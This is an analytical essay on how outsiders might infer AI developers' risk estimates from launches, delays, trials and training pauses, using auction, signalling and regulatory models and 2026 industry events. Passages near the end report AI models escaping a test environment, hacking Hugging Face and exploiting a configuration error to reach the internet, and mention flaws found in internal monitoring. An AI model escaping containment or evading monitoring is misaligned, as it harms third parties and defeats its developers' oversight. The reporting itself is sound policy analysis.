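If the developer predicted its rival correctly, both increases of 20 percentage points would raise the limit by the same amount. Instead, the first raises it by 8 and the second by only 2. The developer must be wrong about its rival in at least one case, and the analyst can tell this without knowing the payoffs.

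To find out what the developer expects, the analyst needs another assumption. Suppose the developer correctly judges the chance that its rival races when the rival's cost is high or medium. Each extra 20 points of probability is then worth 8, and a limit of 28 for a low-cost rival implies that the developer puts the chance at 45%, when the true figure is 60%. But if the developer is right when the cost is high or low, it must put the chance at 52% in the medium case, when the true figure is 40%. The same choices could therefore come from a developer that underestimates the chance of its rival racing or from one that overestimates it. The test would also miss a developer that always put the chance 20 points too high.

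Aguirregabiria and Magesan (2020), in *Identification and Estimation of Dynamic Games*, prove general versions of these results. An exclusion restriction is enough to test whether a firm's expectations are correct, but to recover them, the analyst must also know the firm's expectations at two values of the excluded variable. They applied the method to competition between McDonald's and Burger King in Britain. Their excluded variable was the rival's store network in the previous year, which affects the rival's cost of expanding it but, they assumed, has no direct effect on the other chain's profit. They also assumed that each chain predicted its rival correctly in places close to the rival's existing stores, where prediction was easier.

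The study found significant evidence that firms had mistaken expectations about their rivals. Assuming instead that all expectations were correct made competition seem to have a much smaller effect on profits. A firm that misjudges its rival responds weakly to what the rival actually does, and an analyst can easily mistake this weak response for indifference to the rival.

This method would be difficult to apply to AI developers, even with a suitable variable. The two chains made decisions in many separate places, whereas AI developers compete in something closer to a single world market. According to the survey, models of this kind also commonly assume that the analyst knows how firms' private gains and costs are distributed. I made a similar assumption in the table, where I supposed that the analyst had already worked out the developer's limits. But an AI developer's private cost includes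 the expected harm, which is what we are trying to find out.

 

An analyst can sometimes avoid the problem by looking at extreme cases. If a rival's costs are so high that it will certainly hold back, the developer doesn't have to guess what the rival will do, so its choice reflects only its own payoffs. *Discerning Solution Concepts* (2019) uses player-specific variables like these costs, which vary very widely, to recover payoffs without assuming the usual kind of equilibrium. For AI developers, the closest equivalent would be a period when a company clearly had no rival that could catch up.

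### Ignoring what rivals know

A developer can also predict its rival's behaviour correctly and still miss what that behaviour reveals. Eyster and Rabin's 2005 model of partial correction for the winner's curse describes this mistake. In a *cursed equilibrium*, players know how often their rivals take each action but wholly or partly ignore how those actions depend on what the rivals know.

Suppose the hazard is the average of two developers' estimates, each equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 20%. One developer's estimate is 6%. Its rival decides at the same time and launches only if the rival's estimate is below 10%. The first developer's launch makes a difference only if the rival holds back, in which case the rival's estimate averages 15% and the hazard averages 10.5%. A fully cursed developer ignores the link between the rival's choice and its estimate, so it uses the rival's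 overall average of 10% and calculates a hazard of 8%.

If the developer accepts a hazard of up to 9%, it launches only because it is cursed. An outsider who thinks the developer allowed for the rival's information will conclude that the developer's own estimate was at most 3%, half the true figure.

### An experiment with a known risk

We can't compare the risk inferred from a real AI developer's choices with the risk the developer had in mind. Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, created a race in which the players knew the risk. They recruited 471 people through Prolific, an online research platform, and 340 completed the experiment.

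The participants played in pairs, each taking the role of a company. In every round, each player chose a safe move, which took them one step forward, or an unsafe move, which took them one and a half. An unsafe move also earned more that round. The race lasted at least five rounds, and after that each round had a 20% chance of being the last. Whoever was ahead at the end won 100 units, worth £2, and tied players split the prize.

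The winner then risked a setback that would wipe out all their earnings from the race. The probability of this setback was the share of the winner's moves that were unsafe, multiplied by a maximum risk of 10%, 60% or 90%. For example, if the maximum was 60% and half the winner's moves were unsafe, the risk was 30%. The loser faced no such risk.

The next table uses the researchers' formulas to give a player's expected earnings when the player and the opponent each stick to one kind of move.

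| Maximum risk | Safe against safe | Safe against unsafe | Unsafe against safe | Unsafe against unsafe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 59 | 5.4 | 109.4 | 61.2 |
| 60% | 59 | 5.4 | 48.6 | 27.2 |
| 90% | 59 | 5.4 | 12.2 | 6.8 |

If playing safe and playing unsafe are the only strategies, then at a risk of either 60% or 90% it is an equilibrium for both players to play safe, and also for both to play unsafe. But the two risks should lead to different behaviour. A player who cares only about expected earnings should play unsafe at 60% if they think there is more than about a 32% chance that their opponent will, but at 90% only if they think that chance is more than about 97%.

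Excluding the first round, 56% of moves were unsafe in both the 60% and 90% groups, although the researchers had predicted that people would play more safely at 90%. They later added the 10% group, in which 64% of moves were unsafe. That difference was statistically significant in a simple comparison, but not after they adjusted for the course of the race and the players' backgrounds. Each player's attitude to risk, which the researchers measured by asking them to choose one of six gambles, didn't predict how they played.

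An outsider who saw only the moves in this experiment could not have told a maximum risk of 60% from one of 90%. Choices should reveal risk here if they do anywhere, because the harm fell only on the player who took the risk and so didn't cancel out as a shared catastrophe does in a race.

The opponent's last move was a better guide. If a player had just moved safely and the race was about level, the odds of an unsafe move were about 1.8 times as high when the opponent had just moved unsafely. Players who had fallen behind were also more likely to play unsafe, but the evidence for this is weaker than the paper's title suggests. The pattern applies when both players have just moved safely, and it is statistically significant in only one of the two fullest versions of the analysis. After a player's own unsafe move, the estimated relationship is reversed. The researchers looked for these patterns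 only after their original predictions had failed, and they warn against treating them as cause and effect.

Mistaken expectations might explain some of the unsafe play, but we can't tell how much. The researchers asked participants afterwards what they had expected their opponents to do, but the paper doesn't report the answers. Some participants may also have found the game hard to work out, even though they had to pass a comprehension test.

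We should be cautious about applying these results to AI companies. The participants were individuals making quick decisions for a bonus of at most £5. A company has more at stake, more time, and staff who can calculate the consequences. But the participants knew the exact formula for the risk, which no AI developer does.

### The same race with language models

In *Humans Are More Diverse*, Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues (2026) had language models play the same game. The table compares the percentage of unsafe moves in some of their results with the percentage in the human results and the percentage predicted by a theoretical model in which successful strategies spread through a population.

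| Player | 10% maximum risk | 60% maximum risk | 90% maximum risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Theoretical model | 99 | 98 | 2 |
| Humans | 64 | 56 | 56 |
| GPT-5-nano | 12 | 15 | 15 |
| GPT-5.4-nano | 58 | 50 | 57 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 100 | 72 | 54 |

Gemini 3 Flash played unsafe clearly less often as the risk rose, while GPT-5-nano played cautiously at every level. Claude Opus 5 responded even more sharply than Gemini, playing unsafe almost always at the lowest risk and almost never at the highest. An outsider could therefore infer a lot about the risk from Claude Opus 5's moves but almost nothing from GPT-5-nano's. At a maximum risk of 90%, Gemini 3 Flash and the humans played unsafe about equally often, so an outsider couldn't tell from that rate alone which of them was responding to the danger.

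Players with similar rates of unsafe play could be following different rules. GPT-5.4-nano played unsafe about as often as the humans did, but the opponent's last move predicted the model's next move much less well than it did for humans. Pham and colleagues also changed the models' behaviour by describing the company's executive as more or less willing to take risks. Moving from the most cautious description to the boldest raised the share of unsafe moves by 50 to 98 percentage points, depending on the model.

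These results come from small exploratory tests, with only ten races for each of the three language models at each risk level in the table. A model may also make a sensible-looking move without following the game. A small model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, correctly answered 97% of the researchers' questions about the rules but only 22% of those that asked it to update the state of the race. An outsider who treated its moves as considered responses to the risk would assume an understanding it didn't have.

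## When developers know their decisions are being read

Regulators, customers and investors act on what they infer from an AI developer's decisions, so the developer may launch or hold back partly to influence their conclusions. A firm that bids to repave a road, by contrast, rarely has reason to care what an economist later infers from its bid.

### A reputation term in the launch rule

Let R be the value of what a launch does for the developer's reputation, compared with holding back. R is negative if holding back would impress people more. The developer now launches when

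B + R ≥ pL,

so a launch shows only that p is at most (B + R)/L.

R and outsiders' inferences depend on each other. Suppose outsiders know that the gain is $2 billion and the loss is $40 billion, and think the developer's risk estimate is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 10%. With these numbers, a developer that launches always looks 5 percentage points less worried, on average, than one that holds back. If investors reward confidence and each point less of apparent worry is worth $240 million to the developer, launching adds $1.2 billion. If the developer instead wants to please a regulator that rewards caution, and each point more of apparent worry is worth $160 million, launching costs it $800 million.

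| Audience | Highest risk at which it launches | Average estimate if it launches | Average estimate if it holds back |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5% | 2.5% | 7.5% |
| Investors who reward confidence | 8% | 4% | 9% |
| Regulator that rewards caution | 3% | 1.5% | 6.5% |

An analyst who ignores reputation uses the first row for every developer. If a developer thinks the risk is 7% but launches to reassure investors, the analyst will infer an estimate of 5% or less. If a developer thinks the risk is 4% but holds back to please a regulator, the analyst will infer an estimate of 5% or more.

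The investors in the second row understand the developer's motive, so on average they aren't fooled. The developer still launches at an estimated risk of 7%, because holding back would make them think its estimate was about 9%. It can therefore be forced to keep showing confidence even though nobody fully believes it.

### When a costly action is informative

In 1973, the economist Michael Spence worked out when an action can reveal a hidden quality even though everyone knows that people might take it for show. In his example, employers can't see how able job applicants are, but able people find education easier. A degree then identifies the able applicants if getting one is worthwhile for them but not for the others.

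A delay can work in the same way, because a worried developer benefits more from it. Suppose one developer puts the risk at 4% and another at 1%, and either would lose $40 billion if the harm occurred. Each month of delay costs $200 million in revenue, and the extra testing removes a tenth of the original risk. A month of delay therefore reduces expected loss by $160 million for the worried developer and $40 million for the other, leaving net costs of $40 million and $160 million respectively.

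If a reputation for taking the danger seriously is worth $320 million, the unworried developer will imitate any delay of up to two months, and the worried one will accept up to eight. Outsiders therefore learn nothing from a one-month delay, but they can infer from a three-month delay that the developer is worried. The more they reward delay, the longer a delay must be to support that inference, because the unworried developer becomes willing to wait longer. If the reputation were worth twice as much, for example, the unworried developer would also wait three months.

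For a delay to show worry, the two developers' costs must differ because one is more worried, but in practice they often differ for other reasons. Suppose the unworried developer is short of computing power and could serve few customers anyway, so a month's delay costs it only $60 million in revenue. Its net cost is $20 million a month, and it can easily match an eight-month delay. Restricted access has the same weakness, because a company that couldn't have sold its system to everyone gives up little by limiting it to selected customers.

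To show credibly that it considers the risk low, a developer needs a signal that would cost a more worried developer more. For example, it could set aside $5 billion that it would forfeit if its system caused serious harm. The expected cost would be $200 million for a developer that puts the risk at 4%, and $50 million for one that puts it at 1%. If a reputation for safety is worth $100 million, only the second developer would make this commitment, and an outsider could conclude that its risk estimate is at most 2%. The outsider doesn't need to know L, because the contract fixes the stake. However, this works only for harms that the company would survive.

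A developer can easily publish a commitment, so the commitment's value as a signal depends on how much breaking it would hurt the developer. *Decoding Intentions* (2023), by Andrew Imbrie, Owen Daniels and Helen Toner of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, applied ideas about costly signals from international relations to AI. It distinguished public commitments that are embarrassing to abandon from costs that a company pays at the start, pays continually or can later recover. One of its examples was Anthropic's decision to hold back its chatbot Claude until a competitor had released a similar product. The paper compared OpenAI unfavorably with Anthropic, and Toner was on OpenAI's board at the time. A developer that wants credit for this kind of restraint has to announce it, and an announcement is easier to stage than a delay. In this case, outsiders learned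 about the delay from Anthropic's own later account.

### Why more firms can tell a regulator less

Regulators can also ask developers about the danger directly. Callander and Li (2024), in *Regulating an Innovative Industry*, study a regulator that must decide whether to allow an innovation and can learn about its effects only from firms that would profit from it. They find that competition makes this harder.

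In the model, one firm, the incumbent, dominates the existing market. If the regulator approves the innovation, every firm offers a new product and the best one takes the whole market. The firms know how good all the products will be, but the regulator doesn't. Each firm can recommend approval, recommend prohibition, or say nothing, but it can't prove anything it says.

A firm with no stake in the existing market recommends approval whenever its own product would win, even if that product would be worse for society than what people already have, so the regulator learns nothing about quality from its advice. The incumbent has something to lose, so it recommends approval only if its new product would both win and beat its current one. The regulator can trust that recommendation. But the incumbent also opposes good innovations that would let a rival replace it.

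Suppose each firm's new product has an even chance of being better than the existing one, and the regulator is so averse to harm that it bans any new product the incumbent doesn't support.

| Number of firms | Chance that some new product is an improvement | Chance of approval |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 50% |
| 2 | 75% | 38% |
| 5 | 97% | 19% |
| 10 | 99.9% | 10% |

Extra firms make a good product more likely, but they make the incumbent less likely to be the one that offers it.

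A less cautious regulator will approve by default once there are enough firms, because the best of many products is probably good. It then refuses approval only if no firm recommends it. If every new product would be worse than the existing one, the regulator finds out only when the incumbent has the best new product, which happens 20% of the time with five firms. The other 80% of the time, a rival asks for approval and gets it.

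Callander and Li examine three remedies:

- *A temporary monopoly.* The regulator gives the incumbent sole use of the innovation for a fixed period. Suppose the incumbent earns 100 a year now, would earn 150 with the innovation, and would lose the market to a rival when the period ended. If it values each year's profit at 90% of the previous year's, it needs at least 11 years of protection before it will recommend approval. If it would earn 300, it needs only four. The regulator can't tailor the period because it doesn't know these profits.
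- *More competition in the existing market.* The regulator lets firms compete with the old technology first, then listens to whichever wins. This doesn't increase the number of firms it can trust, but it helps if the firm that wins with the old technology is also likely to win with the new one.
- *Takeovers.* The incumbent buys the rival with the best product and then has every reason to recommend approval. In the model this leads to the best outcome for society, but the rival sells for nothing because it could never have persuaded the regulator by itself. It would have had little reason to develop the product.

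The paper presents AI as a leading application, but I think one assumption fits AI badly. In the model, a harmful product is also a poor one that earns its maker little, which is why the incumbent's interests are close to the regulator's. But a dangerous AI system could be very profitable. The model also treats the quality of each firm's product as independent, so harm is unlikely when there are many firms. If developers share the same hazard, adding more of them doesn't make harm less likely.

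The result also depends on firms staying silent when they have nothing to gain. Callander and Li acknowledge another equilibrium in which all the firms tell the truth and, with at least three firms, the regulator can spot a single liar. They consider this equilibrium unrealistic because firms with no stake in the decision would have to take part.

Callander and Li's model gives an outsider a reason to be careful with warnings as well as reassurance. A leading company that asks a regulator to hold back a new technology may think it is dangerous, or may expect a rival to do better with it. Their historical example is RCA, which dominated AM radio in the 1930s and told the American regulator that FM broadcasts would cause interference. The resulting restrictions delayed FM for years, and RCA then profited from FM.

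### Release, trial or withdrawal

Guerreiro and colleagues, whose rule for approving AI systems was discussed at the start, also work out what an unregulated developer would do. In their model, each user pays for the system, and each user's activity harms everyone a little. The developer shares in this harm, but at most as much as an ordinary household does.

Suppose users will pay $100 each, and the harm falls equally on 999 households and the developer. The developer compares the $100 with its own thousandth of the harm:

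- If it expects each user to cause less than $100,000 of harm in total, it releases the system to everyone immediately.
- If it expects more, it runs a trial with a limited number of users.
- After the trial, it releases the system if its new estimate is below $100,000 and withdraws it otherwise.

A regulator acting in society's interests would use the same rule, but with a limit of $100 on the expected harm that can be accepted without a trial. An outsider who sees an immediate release can therefore conclude only that the developer expects harm of less than a thousand times that limit. A developer that bore none of the harm would release the system whatever it believed.

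A voluntary trial would be much stronger evidence, since it would imply that the developer expected more than $100,000 of harm from each user. It is hard to believe that most developers who run trials expect that much harm. They probably bear more of the harm than they do in the model, through lawsuits and lost customers, or run trials for other reasons, such as their reputation.

The size of a trial is also informative, but hard to interpret. The developer chooses it by comparing what it might gain from good results with what it expects to lose on each user during the trial. In a version of the model where quadrupling the number of users doubles the chance of learning something, halving the ratio of that gain to that loss makes the trial a quarter as large. A small trial could therefore mean that the developer is very worried, that it doubts the results will be good enough to allow a release,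 or that it cares little about future profits.

To see why taxes fail, suppose the regulator expects each user to cause $150 of harm and the developer expects $50. If the developer must pay for whatever harm occurs, it expects to pay about $50 per user and releases the system to everyone, although the regulator wanted a trial. The regulator could instead charge for the harm it expects. But an optimistic developer also expects a trial to go well, so it would still include too many users. To correct this, the regulator would have to charge optimists more, and every developer would then claim to be pessimistic. An outsider who believed those claims would think the whole industry was worried.

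The two-stage rule, which makes full release depend on the results of any trial, avoids this by limiting the trial's size. If the regulator expects an immediate release to do too much harm, it caps the trial at the size it prefers. Any developer at least as optimistic as the regulator would have chosen a trial at least that large, so these developers all run trials exactly at the cap. The rule still works when limited liability would make fines ineffective.

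As a side effect, developers with very different beliefs now behave identically, so an outsider can no longer tell them apart. Only a developer more pessimistic than the regulator would stand out, because it would run a smaller trial than the rule allows.

The rule is less useful for disasters. If nobody can reverse a release, a trial has no value in the model, and the regulator must either approve or forbid the system. The model also treats the harm from a trial as proportional to the number of users, whereas a sufficiently dangerous system might cause a catastrophe with very few users.

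### Choosing not to find out

A developer may prefer not to investigate risks if others will act on what it learns, so it may not have the private estimate assumed so far. In *Regulation and responsible innovation*, Figueroa, Guadalupi and Lemus model a firm that divides its resources between developing a product and studying its possible harms. Any findings become public, and the regulator can fine the firm only if there is proof of harm.

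Figueroa and colleagues find that rules which lead the regulator to act efficiently after launch leave the firm with no reason to investigate a product's harm before launch. If the expected harm is modest, the regulator allows the product when nobody knows how harmful it is, so an investigation can only bring a fine. If the expected harm is large, the regulator bans the product unless someone has established how harmful it is, and in that case sets a fine that takes all the profit. Competition makes each firm investigate less, although several firms together may still learn more than one would, especially if luck largely determines who wins the market.

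An outsider who correctly inferred such a developer's low risk estimate might therefore learn only that it hadn't looked very hard.

### Putting evaluators inside the company

Outsiders could avoid much of this guesswork if they could see a developer's evidence. In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, pledged to place independent evaluators inside the company with access similar to an employee's, and Sam Altman said OpenAI would do the same.

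Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) explains why testing a finished model isn't enough. Apollo, which studies whether AI models covertly work against their developers, points out that some of the most severe risks may arise while a company uses a model internally, long before release. Many risks also depend on the company's procedures as much as on the model.

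This kind of access already had some precedent. For its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI, examined the most capable internal models of Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. METR (2026) also reviewed Anthropic's argument that its models posed very little risk of catastrophe by automating research. According to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, the reviewers saw a draft of Anthropic's internal review and five passages that the company had removed from the public version. Anthropic also answered more than two dozen of their questions. An internal review is probably much closer to the decision-makers' assessment than anything an outsider could infer from a launch.

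Anthropic has moved faster than OpenAI since the pledges. *An update on independent evaluators* (Anthropic, October 2026) announced that METR had begun to receive employee-like access and would publish its results. Anthropic is also working with SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture, whose independence is more doubtful. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that Anthropic pays Accenture directly for the work and that the two already run a joint business group. A group of evaluators had argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators shouldn't have other significant business with the companies they assess.

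In November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named four assessors: Apollo, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six who will work inside OpenAI for four months. UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*, relaying a TechCrunch report, says their access covers only agreed claims, models and periods. They may talk only to employees OpenAI has selected, although they can suggest names. OpenAI may withhold information for security or commercial reasons, but has agreed not to withhold information merely because it is unfavourable.

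Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the choice of assessors but argues that these terms fall short of Altman's pledge. He seems to be right, since companies don't normally choose which colleagues their employees can talk to.

The companies have also tried to control what evaluators publish. Amodei had said that evaluators should publish their key findings "without editorial control". But Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* cites two people familiar with the talks who said both companies were still seeking strict control in early October, partly to protect trade secrets. Anthropic replied that evaluators it had worked with before decide what to publish, but that it reserves the right to approve reports by new ones. OpenAI said it wanted only to remove confidential information, and that evaluators could disclose any major removals.

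Employees may also be reluctant to speak openly. *AI's quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (CNBC, 2026) reports that OpenAI dismissed three employees, two of whom believed they were dismissed for how they had communicated with outside evaluators. OpenAI disputed this and said all three had broken its rules on sensitive information.

The terms of evaluators' access and reporting determine whether a company's decision to let them in is informative. Suppose letting them in brings a reputational benefit worth $500 million, and a company hiding a serious problem would lose $2 billion if evaluators published it. If they had a 50% chance of finding and publishing the problem, the company would expect to lose $1 billion and would keep them out. If limits on their access and reports cut that chance to 20%, it would expect to lose only $400 million and would let them in. Outsiders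 could then no longer tell it apart from a company with nothing to hide.

Apollo can at least publicise some of these limits. Under the terms Mowshowitz quotes, it can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo establishes it independently. But if OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo can say so and explain how this limits its conclusions. Like a developer's decision to hold back, a refusal could reflect bad news or an ordinary commercial reason.

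It is too early to judge the results. METR published reviews of two sections of Anthropic's latest risk report in October and November. It also reported that one of its employees and a colleague from Redwood Research, another safety organisation, had found new weaknesses in OpenAI's internal monitoring after three weeks of testing. Apollo's two reports on OpenAI will probably not appear before 2027.

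Evaluators' findings don't directly reveal what a company's leaders believe, but an outsider could compare the findings with the decision to launch, just as they could with a developer's own stated risk estimate. If launching made sense only at a much lower risk than the evaluators found, and reputation didn't explain the decision, the leaders probably didn't accept the evaluators' figure.

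## Applying the method to AI developers' decisions

An auction study may cover thousands of auctions held under fixed rules, but a study of AI developers has only a handful of companies and perhaps a few dozen major decisions, no two of them much alike. In the earlier example, even 20 identical auctions were too few to estimate a firm's cost precisely.

The decisions also depend on one another. In July 2026, OpenAI's models broke out of a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, along with four other services. In the eight weeks from 7 August, OpenAI slowed its work on Astra, announced that it had paused some training, restarted its largest training run, released Astra, paused training again and resumed it. It also tightened its own security rules during this period. The six decisions about Astra and training are not independent evidence, because they were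 mostly one company's response to the same summer's events.

Nobody seems to have published an estimate for an AI developer, which isn't surprising given how little data there is. Gan's illustrative thresholds for accepting a month's delay come closest.

### A nearer precedent from medicine

Medical products are a better comparison than road contracts, because their makers also have to decide how much to test something that might hurt people. Collard-Wexler, Grennan and Steck (2024), in *Regulating New Product Testing*, model that decision for coronary stents, the small tubes that hold arteries open. They calibrated the model to the market between 2004 and 2013 by setting its parameters to match existing data and estimates.

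In the model, doctors value a stent at

Q − (ρ/2)σ²,

where Q is its expected quality, σ² measures how uncertain that quality is, and ρ measures how much doctors dislike uncertainty. Each test costs the firm money and reduces σ². The firm chooses the number of tests that maximises its expected profit, much as the developer in our earlier example chose how much to spend on safeguards.

Without regulation, the model's firms run an average of 7.8 tests on a product that looks better than 90% of the others, but only 0.3 on a middling one. All the products start out equally uncertain, but reducing that uncertainty is worth more for a product that will sell well. More testing in the model therefore reflects a firm's confidence in its product rather than worry. AI developers may likewise test more because they expect to sell a lot, so an outsider who assumed that they test most when they are most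 afraid could be wrong about whether more testing signals more worry, as well as by how much.

Collard-Wexler and his co-authors could compare two markets for stents. During the years they studied, the European Union required little testing and the United States required much more. They could see which products companies chose to sell when the rules were light, how much doctors learned from extra testing, and how much that testing was worth in the market. For AI, we mostly see the models that companies decided to release, and we have no similar market with stricter tests for comparison.

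The model also avoids the main difficulty in our problem, because it leaves no private assessment to infer. Stents have a small group of expert buyers, and the researchers assume that a regulator validates the test results, so the firm and the doctors always know the same things about quality. Doctors also choose stents for the patients who would be harmed by a bad one, so doubts about a stent reduce its sales. If an AI system's victims are mostly people who never bought it, we can learn much less about the danger from its sales.

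### Looking for a cost shifter

Somaini's method needs cost shifters that vary enough to be useful. The table shows how four kinds of event measure up.

| Event | Changes only one developer's costs? | Carries news about the hazard? | Varies enough? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip or power shortage at one developer | Sometimes, but developers share suppliers | Not directly, though it may reduce testing | Perhaps, but outsiders may not see its size |
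| Rival's release | No, it changes the competition for everyone | Yes | Happens often, but the rival chooses when |
| Funding round or share sale | Not if rivals hold shares | Sometimes, through its timing and disclosures | Too few large ones |
| New state law or liability rule | Rarely, since it usually covers all large developers | Yes, if lawmakers are reacting to an incident | Usually a single starting date |

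A local power failure is probably the best candidate. Suppose a storm cuts a developer's computing power for two months. This gives the developer a reason not to launch that has nothing to do with how dangerous AI is. A rival that had been treating the developer's inaction as a warning should now worry less. The rival also faces less competition, so it has less need to hurry. If it sped up anyway, that would be some evidence that it had been learning from the inaction, though it might just want to win customers the developer could no longer serve.

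Most shortages have wider effects than a storm. According to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic S-1 Confronts Doomsday*, Anthropic depends on chips made in Taiwan and on infrastructure from Microsoft, Amazon, Google and Broadcom, and the major cloud providers compete with it through their own models. Anthropic also rents computing power from a rival, SpaceXAI, the AI business of the rocket company SpaceX. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity* (2026) reports that Anthropic agreed to spend up to $120.5 billion on it. A fault at a SpaceXAI data centre could therefore affect both developers.

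Computing power also affects what a developer knows. OpenAI estimates in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that monitoring its models takes roughly 20% of the computing power needed to run them. A developer short of chips may cut back on monitoring and testing, and end up with a poorer signal about risk.

A rival's release fails more clearly. It gives the developer a reason to hurry by threatening its sales. It also suggests that the rival's tests went well, and the developer gets further reassurance if months pass without a disaster. All of these make the developer more willing to launch, so an outsider who saw it launch soon afterwards couldn't tell whether it was responding to competition or to evidence that the risk was lower.

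Anthropic listed its shares in November 2026, while OpenAI doesn't plan to go public until next year, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *Anthropic began trading after biggest IPO*. Anthropic's sale also affected other companies. The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026) reports that Alphabet and Microsoft took part in a private share sale alongside the public one, and that Google's stake in Anthropic was worth more than $100 billion at the offer price. Google therefore has a direct interest in how its rival does. The American stock market also rose on the morning of the listing, which NBC attributed to relief about AI shares, so the sale may have made it easier for other developers to raise money.

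A new liability rule usually changes every large developer's costs on the same day, so it is a poor cost shifter. But it adds a known amount to what a developer would lose in a disaster, which could let us put an upper limit on the developer's risk estimate. Suppose a law makes developers pay an extra $20 billion if their systems cause serious harm, and a developer still launches for a gain of $2 billion. Its estimate of the risk must be at most 10%, even if we know nothing about its other losses. As with the $5 billion deposit in the last section, this limit holds only if the developer would survive the disaster and could pay.

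None of these events is good enough to estimate a full model, but we can still apply the simpler launch rule to individual decisions and see what limits it gives.

### The restricted release of Claude Mythos

On 7 April 2026, Anthropic announced the model Claude Mythos Preview but gave access only to selected partners, through a programme called Project Glasswing. *Anthropic's Project Glasswing—restricting Claude Mythos to security researchers—sounds necessary to me* (Willison, 2026) reports Anthropic's explanation that the model was so good at finding security flaws that the software industry needed time to prepare. It had already found thousands of serious flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser.

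The restriction cost Anthropic whatever extra money it would have made by selling Mythos to everyone. If the company was acting on its own expected losses, it must have thought the restriction would reduce them by at least that much. Suppose the extra sales were worth $1 billion and Anthropic would have lost $40 billion if attackers had used the model to do serious damage. Anthropic must then have thought the restriction reduced the probability of such damage by at least 2.5 percentage points, so its estimate of that probability under a general release was at least 2.5%.

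This loss is Anthropic's own, whereas most of the damage from a wave of cyberattacks would fall on the hospitals, banks and other organisations attacked. We can't tell from the decision how much of the $40 billion would be legal exposure and how much concern for other people.

There are at least two other explanations for the restriction:

- *A shortage of computing power.* If Anthropic could have served few extra customers, a general release might have earned only $100 million more, and the minimum estimate falls to 0.25%.
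- *Reputation.* *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries* reports that Anthropic published a 244-page description of the model, the first time it had done so for a model it wasn't selling. Withholding a model because it is too powerful is good publicity, and may have been worth some lost sales.

People also disagree about what the restriction was for. Guerreiro and colleagues treat Glasswing as a real example of the trials in their model, which a developer runs to learn about the danger before a wider release. Willison's account suggests that Anthropic already knew about the danger and wanted to give defenders a head start. A developer might run a trial even if its risk estimate is fairly low, because it may be unsure, but giving defenders a head start makes sense only if it thinks the danger is substantial and that waiting will reduce it.

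A head start is also of little use if a rival is about to release something equally capable. If a head start was the purpose, Anthropic probably believed it was at least a few months ahead of its rivals. The decision may therefore be as much evidence of Anthropic's view of its rivals as of its view of the risk.

Anthropic seems to have expected the danger to fall. WaveSpeed's *What Is Claude Mythos Preview*, a post on a technology vendor's blog, quotes the company as saying that it did not plan a general release of this model but eventually wanted customers to use models of the same class "safely" and "at scale". An outsider should therefore treat the 2.5% as a limit only on Anthropic's estimate for a general release in April, not on its estimate for a similar model released a year later, after defenders had fixed more of the flaws.

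### Anthropic's revised promise to pause

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy is its rulebook for developing dangerous models. According to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026), the company had committed to pausing the training of powerful models in some circumstances. It rewrote the policy in February 2026, and Semafor reported at the time that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

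The race condition gives one reason to make that change, because pausing prevents little harm if a rival will build an equally dangerous system anyway. A company could therefore adopt the new policy whether it put the risk at 1% or 40%, as long as it was sure enough that a rival would build such a system.

We can't put a limit on Anthropic's risk estimate from the rewrite alone, because a company gives up very little by adopting a policy until it has to follow it. But the rewrite affects what we can infer from later decisions. Under the old promise, an outsider who trusted Anthropic could take continued training as a sign that the company considered its safeguards adequate. Under the new one, this inference works only when Anthropic has a significant lead. Without that lead, the company could consider its safeguards inadequate and keep training without breaking its own rules.

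Legal exposure could also explain the change. A company preparing to sell shares has good reason to withdraw a promise it might break, since investors could later claim it had misled them. Commercial pressure is another possible explanation. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads the company's share prospectus as claiming that it will lose to its rivals unless it manages to use AI to build better AI. If Anthropic's leaders believe that, they would be reluctant to keep a promise to stop, even if they thought the danger was small.

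According to Mowshowitz, Anthropic says in the prospectus that it won't slow down alone. It will host embedded evaluators regardless of what others do, but the rest of its proposal for pacing AI development depends on the whole industry. This is consistent with the February policy, which makes it a little harder to dismiss the rewrite as a temporary convenience.

### OpenAI's training pauses

OpenAI's pauses look like stronger evidence, because the company gave something up. After the Hugging Face incident, it stopped running its leading models in research clusters wherever they could execute code or use tools that could reach the internet. For two weeks, it also paused reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding successful behaviour, on its latest models intended for release. OpenAI says that meeting its new security standards came at "great cost" and delayed research.

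The pause was only partial (Fortune, *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks*, 2026). Smaller training runs and evaluations continued while the largest planned run stayed on hold until OpenAI restarted it on 28 August. In September, OpenAI again paused training of its most capable models after a research model exploited a configuration error to get limited internet access. This second pause lasted 11 days (Tribune, *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*), and training resumed on 1 October (The Straits Times, *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul*, 2026).

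Suppose the August pause cost OpenAI $600 million and another serious incident would have cost it $40 billion. The pause was then worthwhile only if the repairs lowered the probability of such an incident by at least 1.5 percentage points. The threshold would be 15 points for a $4 billion incident and 0.15 points for a $400 billion one.

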